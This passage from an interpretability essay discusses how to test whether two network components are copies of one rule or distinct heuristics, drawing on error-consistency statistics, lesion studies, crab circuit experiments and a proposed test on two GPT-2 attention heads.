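A network is unified within a task if the parts that contribute to the task follow a common rule, and unified across tasks if it uses the same procedure for several tasks. A network can be unified in both ways.

A model can reuse a mechanism across tasks without following a single rule within each task. Claude 3.5 Haiku's two pathways for addition follow different rules, but its last-digit feature also helps it predict dates in journal citations. Llama's adder is more unified in both respects.

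We can easily overestimate how unified language models are across tasks because we expect them to resemble people, who can usually follow a rhyme scheme if they can explain it. Queloz and Beckmann cite an experiment by Mancoridis et al. (2025) in which GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem must rhyme. But when it had to complete such a poem, it paired "out" with "soft", and when asked whether those words rhyme, it correctly answered that they do not. This behaviour does not show whether the relevant mechanism was missing, inactive or outweighed by others.

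Neither kind of unity implies that a system has a goal. A pocket calculator applies one procedure to every sum but has no goal. A system can also pursue one goal by several methods. A chess program may take its first moves from a stored list, search ahead in the middle of the game and look up the endgame in a table, but it plays to win throughout. Counting a system's algorithms therefore doesn't show whether it has one goal. To find that out, we need to know whether its choices consistently favour the same outcomes.

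This also limits what theorems about idealized agents can establish. Some, such as a 1970 result by Conant and Ashby and a 2024 result by Richens and Everitt, imply that a system that performs well enough must contain some internal structure corresponding to its environment. Geiger and colleagues compare these theorems to the one by Sutter and colleagues because the agent theorems also put no restriction on the mapping that reveals the structure. A network made of many unrelated heuristics could satisfy such a theorem as well as a network that runs a single algorithm.

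## Observations that separate copies from distinct heuristics

Researchers can tell copies from distinct heuristics by looking for inputs and interventions where a common rule and two separate rules lead to different results. The table lists six ways to do this. A part's settings are numbers such as the frequency of a circle in modular addition.

| Test | Copies predict | Distinct heuristics predict | What could mislead |
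|---|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | Both parts go wrong on the same inputs | The parts go wrong on different inputs, except those that are hard for any rule | Hard inputs can make different rules fail together, and copies with different settings can fail separately |
| Transfer between input types | A part found on one type of input also works on the others | Each part works mainly on its own type | A large circuit may contain a smaller one, or every type of input may use both rules |
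| Swapping internal states | One part's state can replace the other's on any input | Swaps work only where the rules agree | Late states may already contain the answer |
| Selective damage | Removing either part harms the same inputs | Removing each part harms the inputs that its rule covers | Copies with different settings can divide the work, and self-repair can hide the harm |
| Behaviour far from the training data | The parts fail in the same way, or in ways that their settings predict | Each part fails where its own rule stops applying | Extreme inputs may break something that both parts depend on |
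| Mapping one part's weights onto the other's | Changing a few settings is enough | No small change is enough | A flexible mapping can match almost anything, and one rule can have many sets of weights |

### Shared errors

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency to compare how people and neural networks recognize objects. It starts from the observed agreement, the share of inputs on which two systems are both right or both wrong. Two very accurate systems will agree on most inputs by chance, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected if their errors were independent:

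$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}.$$

If two systems are right with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, their expected agreement is $p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. For two systems that are each 90% accurate, this is $0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$.

| Pair of parts, each 90% accurate | Both right | Both wrong | Observed agreement | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
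| Exact copies | 90% | 10% | 1.00 | 1 |
| Separate rules, same hard inputs | 85% | 5% | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Independent errors | 81% | 1% | 0.82 | 0 |
| Separate rules, different hard inputs | 80% | 0% | 0.80 | −0.11 |

The second row uses the earlier example of separately written programs, where 20% of inputs are hard. Its $\kappa$ of 0.44 is well above chance, although the parts share only their hard inputs. When $\kappa$ is computed on only those inputs, it falls to 0 for the separate rules and stays at 1 for the copies.

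The last row is the lowest $\kappa$ possible at this accuracy, so $\kappa$ can give only a weak sign that two accurate parts fail on different inputs. Small samples make this worse. With 160 inputs, two parts with independent errors have a 20% chance of never being wrong together. With 10,000 inputs, they should be wrong together about 100 times, so finding no joint errors would be strong evidence that their weaknesses differ.

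Geirhos and Meding's team tested image-recognition networks and people on the same pictures. In one set of 1,280 pictures, each picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On these, the average $\kappa$ was 0.331 between two people, but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network. It was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. On line drawings, the highest value was 0.793, between an 18-layer network and a 121-layer one.

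Comparing the networks with people is useful because people probably use different methods. If the networks had failed on the same pictures only because those pictures were hard for everyone, people should have failed on them too. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the networks use fairly similar strategies. However, the networks all learned from the same photographs, which could have led different methods to make the same mistakes.

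The paper treats shared errors as necessary but not sufficient for a common strategy. For example, the sorting algorithms Quicksort and Mergesort always give the same output by different steps. The paper also says that a $\kappa$ of zero implies different strategies, but this is too strong for copies with different settings. Two Pizza circles with different frequencies follow the same rule but are weak on different inputs, so their errors could easily have a $\kappa$ of zero or less.

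### Selective damage

A person with an injured knee may be able to walk but not run because running puts more strain on the same joint, so this pattern doesn't show that walking and running depend on different joints. Neuropsychologists call it a single dissociation when damage harms one ability much more than another. In a double dissociation, a second patient has the opposite pattern, and a simple difference in difficulty cannot explain both patterns.

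Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* describes two patients with opposite reading impairments. PW could read 67% of concrete words (such as "bed") but only 13% of abstract ones (such as "loss"), while CAV could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones. Researchers have traditionally taken such pairs as evidence that the brain has a separate module for each ability. By the same reasoning, if removing one attention head harmed a model's performance on one kind of sentence and removing another head harmed its performance on a different kind, the heads would seem to follow different rules.

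In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) produced the same pattern in a single network with no separate parts for the two kinds of word. The network had learned to pronounce 40 words by way of their meanings. It converted letters into a pattern of 98 semantic features through a layer of 10 hidden units. Another 10 "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the semantic features and pulled an approximate meaning towards the correct one.

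Removing connections between the letters and the hidden units mainly impaired reading of abstract words, whereas removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired reading of concrete ones. Concrete words had more semantic features, so the clean-up units could do more to restore their meanings, while abstract words depended more on the direct route from the letters. Every word used both sets of connections, but to different degrees.

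Plaut also found that lesions of the same size had varying effects. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) explain in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* that random damage at either location could produce either deficit. Someone who picked one network with each deficit could report a double dissociation even though both networks had lost the same number of connections from the same place.

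Bullinaria accepts Plaut's simulation but disputes the word "module", since the two locations did contribute differently to the two kinds of word. He also warns about small networks, because in his own simulations with 30 hidden units, a single unit's contribution to an output was often larger than the total, so removing it caused wild changes. This rarely happened with 100 hidden units. In 1995 Bullinaria and Nick Chater had found that apparent double dissociations turned into single ones as networks grew, and Plaut's hidden and clean-up layers had only 10 units each. But Bullinaria also reports that general damage to one large network can produce a strong double dissociation between common words with irregular pronunciations and rare words with regular ones, so using a large network is not enough to justify inferring separate modules from a double dissociation.

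Malharin and colleagues removed the hidden and clean-up units. Their network connected letters directly to semantic features, which were also connected to each other. They trained ten versions on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed a random 10% to 80% of the connections of one type. When they damaged the connections from the letters, most of the 100 networks did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections between features nearly always impaired performance on concrete words more.

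Their criterion was lenient, because any network that did worse on concrete words counted towards a double dissociation, however small the difference. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* argues that apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism can be the two tails of a bell curve. Random damage will sometimes harm one kind of word more and sometimes the other. Repeating the damage many times and comparing averages avoids this problem. In Malharin's experiment, the average difference between the two locations is more informative than the scatter at either one.

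Even a perfectly reliable double dissociation is compatible with copies. The table gives an example with two Pizza circles that add modulo 13, with frequencies 1 and 5. It lists the score of the right answer for two groups of inputs.

| | Inputs differ by 4 or 9 | Inputs differ by 6 or 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Both circles | 0.689 | 0.689 |
| Frequency 1 removed | 0.121 | 0.568 |
| Frequency 5 removed | 0.568 | 0.121 |

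Removing either circle hurts performance most on the inputs where the other is weak. The two circles follow the same rule and differ only in frequency, though traditional reasoning would treat them as two modules for two kinds of sum. Likewise, a double dissociation between two heads would show that they divide the work, but not that they follow different rules. Chater similarly concludes that double dissociation alone is not a reliable guide to the brain's structure, and that researchers have to judge each case alongside other evidence.

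### Extreme conditions and the crab stomach

Crabs and lobsters have a small group of neurons that drives rhythmic movements of the stomach. In each cycle of the pyloric rhythm, three types of neuron fire in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) used computer models to find out how precisely the properties of these neurons must be tuned.

Researchers simplified the lobster's circuit to a model with three neurons and seven connections. Each connection could have one of five or six strengths, including zero, and each neuron came in five or six versions with different ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through its membrane. Of the 20,250,000 possible combinations, about 20% fired in the right order, and 452,516 (2.2%) also fell within the range of 99 real lobsters on 15 measures of timing. These successful models included every combination of neuron versions. In one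 pair with very similar rhythms, every connection strength the researchers compared differed at least threefold.

Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models can show how much real circuits vary. But Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that many of the properties that matter for the rhythm vary two- to sixfold in animal experiments.

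Later experiments tested crab neurons under stress, which Prinz and her co-workers had not done with their models. *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* (Marder, Haddad and colleagues, 2015) reports that when researchers warm the neurons in a dish, the rhythm speeds up but keeps its relative timing over a wide range of temperatures, and different animals respond alike. At higher temperatures the rhythm breaks down, in different ways in different animals. Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, found the same in pacemaker neurons isolated from the rest of the circuit. Above 23°C some sped up, some slowed down and many stopped, apparently in two distinct ways.

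Changing the pH had a similar effect. Haley, Hampton and Marder exposed the neurons of 15 crabs to solutions from pH 5.5 (acidic) to pH 10.4 (alkaline), starting from a normal 7.8 (*Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, 2018). The rhythm generally survived between pH 6.1 and 8.8. At pH 10.4, one animal's rhythm was slow and weak, while another's remained strong.

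These results show that ordinary inputs can be a poor test, because circuits with different settings can behave almost identically under normal conditions and differently under stress. But in the terms used for neural networks, most of these circuits are copies, since they have the same types of neuron, connected in the same way, and differ in the strengths of their connections and currents. Models in which a connection has zero strength are less clear, because a missing connection could change the procedure. Divergence under extreme conditions is therefore evidence against identical copies, but not against copies with different settings.

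A better test would measure the settings under normal conditions and use them to predict how each circuit will fail. If a common rule with those settings predicts the failures, the circuits are copies in the broader sense. The crab experiments did not test this. Haley and colleagues did not measure the animals' underlying currents, though they think differences in those currents almost certainly explain the differences between animals. Past conditions matter too. After the unusually warm winter of 2011–2012, Marder and colleagues found that the rhythm of newly caught crabs survived to 36 or 37°C, higher than in any earlier year.

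The choice of stress also affects how much researchers can learn. At pH 5.5, the neurons of 14 of the 15 crabs stopped firing, which left little evidence of how the circuits differ. Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024), in *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, combined heat with an altered pH, which had little effect on the rhythm at low temperatures but lowered the temperature at which it failed. For a language model, a sentence with two moderately unusual features may similarly reveal more than a string of nonsense on which every head fails.

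Extreme conditions can also change the mechanism itself. In the computer models in *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* (Alonso and Marder, 2020), the contribution of each current to the rhythm shifted smoothly as the temperature rose, so a circuit's behaviour at 30°C may not show how it works at 11°C. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* notes that injecting current into a network of rhythmic neurons can shift their timing and so reveal the strengths of individual connections. This method is gentler than heating the whole circuit and more like an interchange intervention.

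### Comparing weights

Researchers could also examine the weights directly to see whether changing a setting turns one part into the other, as remapping does for circles of different frequencies. But raw weights can differ even when the rule is the same. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) point out in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that rotating, rescaling or reordering a network's neurons can change what each neuron does without changing the algorithm.

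Attention heads have a similar freedom. Leaving out a constant, a head decides how much attention the token with vector $x$ pays to the token with vector $y$ by calculating

$$x\,W_Q W_K^{\top} y^{\top},$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key weights. If we replace $W_Q$ with $W_Q M$ and $W_K$ with $W_K (M^{-1})^{\top}$ for any invertible matrix $M$, then $M$ and $M^{-1}$ cancel and the head attends exactly as before. Two heads can thus have completely different query and key weights and behave identically, so researchers should compare the products $W_Q W_K^{\top}$.

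Whittington and Dorrell also describe a task on which the weights do reveal two algorithms. A network receives three coordinates. The first two are the inputs to an XOR problem, and the third encodes the answer directly, with a margin $\Delta$. When $\Delta$ is large, the network learns to read the third coordinate, using two neurons. When $\Delta$ is small, it solves XOR with four neurons, one for each combination of the first two coordinates. No change of setting turns one solution into the other. An input whose third coordinate contradicted the first two should also distinguish the networks, because only the two-neuron network relies on the third coordinate.

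Comparing weights is harder when two heads are in different layers. The residual stream changes between layers, so the heads may need different weights to implement the same rule. A mapping between their weights that accounts for this change is evidence that the heads are copies only if the mapping is simple.

### An experiment on two heads

Heads 9.9 and 10.6 in GPT-2 small are a suitable pair to test. Head 9.9 is a name mover, and head 10.6 is a backup that also attends to "Mary" and copies it. On ordinary sentences, the signals for the repeated name and for its position agree, so the two heads could behave alike while using different rules. Head 9.9 might rely mainly on the position and head 10.6 mainly on the name.

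The proposed common rule is that each head favours the name that the signals do not mark. We can write a head's contribution to the logit difference between the names as

$$d = a\,s_{\text{place}} + b\,s_{\text{name}},$$

where each $s$ is 1 or −1, as in the formula for the whole circuit. The settings $a$ and $b$ may differ between the heads. With suitable settings this formula could also describe two heads that each use one signal and ignore the other, so the researchers need to decide beforehand how to count that case. Here it counts as two distinct heuristics.

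1. **Give both heads the same input.** Feed head 10.6 the residual stream that head 9.9 normally reads, so that it does not respond to copying that has already happened. Record which name each head favours and by how much.
2. **Prepare two control pairs.** For known copies, duplicate head 9.9 and add small random changes to the duplicate's weights until it is about as accurate as head 10.6. For known distinct heuristics, retrain two versions of head 9.9, one to use only the place signal and the other only the name signal, with similar accuracy.
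3. **Make the signals conflict.** Insert signals from altered sentences so that the place marks one person and the name marks the other. Use these sentences, together with ordinary ones, to estimate $a$ and $b$ for each head.
4. **Test unusual sentences.** Write 10,000 new sentences with three names, invented names, long gaps between mentions or an extra mention of "Mary". Use the settings from step 3 to predict each head's choices. Then sort the sentences by how many other language models get them wrong, and calculate $\kappa$ within each level of difficulty.
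5. **Exchange attention weights.** Make each head write its output using the other's attention weights, and see whether the name it favours changes.

The researchers would commit to the following interpretations before testing the two heads.

| Observation | Favours copies | Favours distinct heuristics | Favours a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting signals | Both heads follow the same signal | One follows the place and the other follows the name | One follows a single signal and the other weighs both about equally |
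| Predictions for unusual sentences | The formula works for both heads | The formula fails, and each head needs a different rule | The formula works for both heads on some types of sentence but misses an extra response in one head on others |
| $\kappa$ at equal difficulty | Close to the known copies | Close to the known distinct heuristics | Close to the copies on some types of sentence and to the distinct heuristics on others |
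| Exchanged attention weights | The heads' choices hardly change | Choices change wherever the proposed rules disagree | Choices change on only some of those sentences |

The table omits ordinary sentences because both hypotheses predict that the heads will agree on them. The conflicting signals and the predictions for unusual sentences should count most. If the formula works for both heads and both follow the same signal, a low $\kappa$ would suggest copies with different settings. If the heads follow different signals, a high $\kappa$ would suggest distinct heuristics that find the same sentences hard. Sorting by difficulty is an imperfect control because the other language models may make the same mistake as both heads.

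Swapping attention weights also helps locate a difference between two heads. If head 10.6, given head 9.9's attention weights, favours the name head 9.9 would have chosen, and the reverse also holds, then the heads copy names in the same way and differ only in how they select them. The mixture of shared and separate methods would then lie within the heads themselves.

The experiment would be inconclusive if $\kappa$ did not separate the control pairs, because it then could not classify heads 9.9 and 10.6 either. It would also be inconclusive if the artificial input in step 1 made head 10.6 behave in a way that it never does in the working model. To check for this, the researchers would remove the three name movers, let head 10.6 read its usual input, and test whether the same formula and settings still predict which name it favours.
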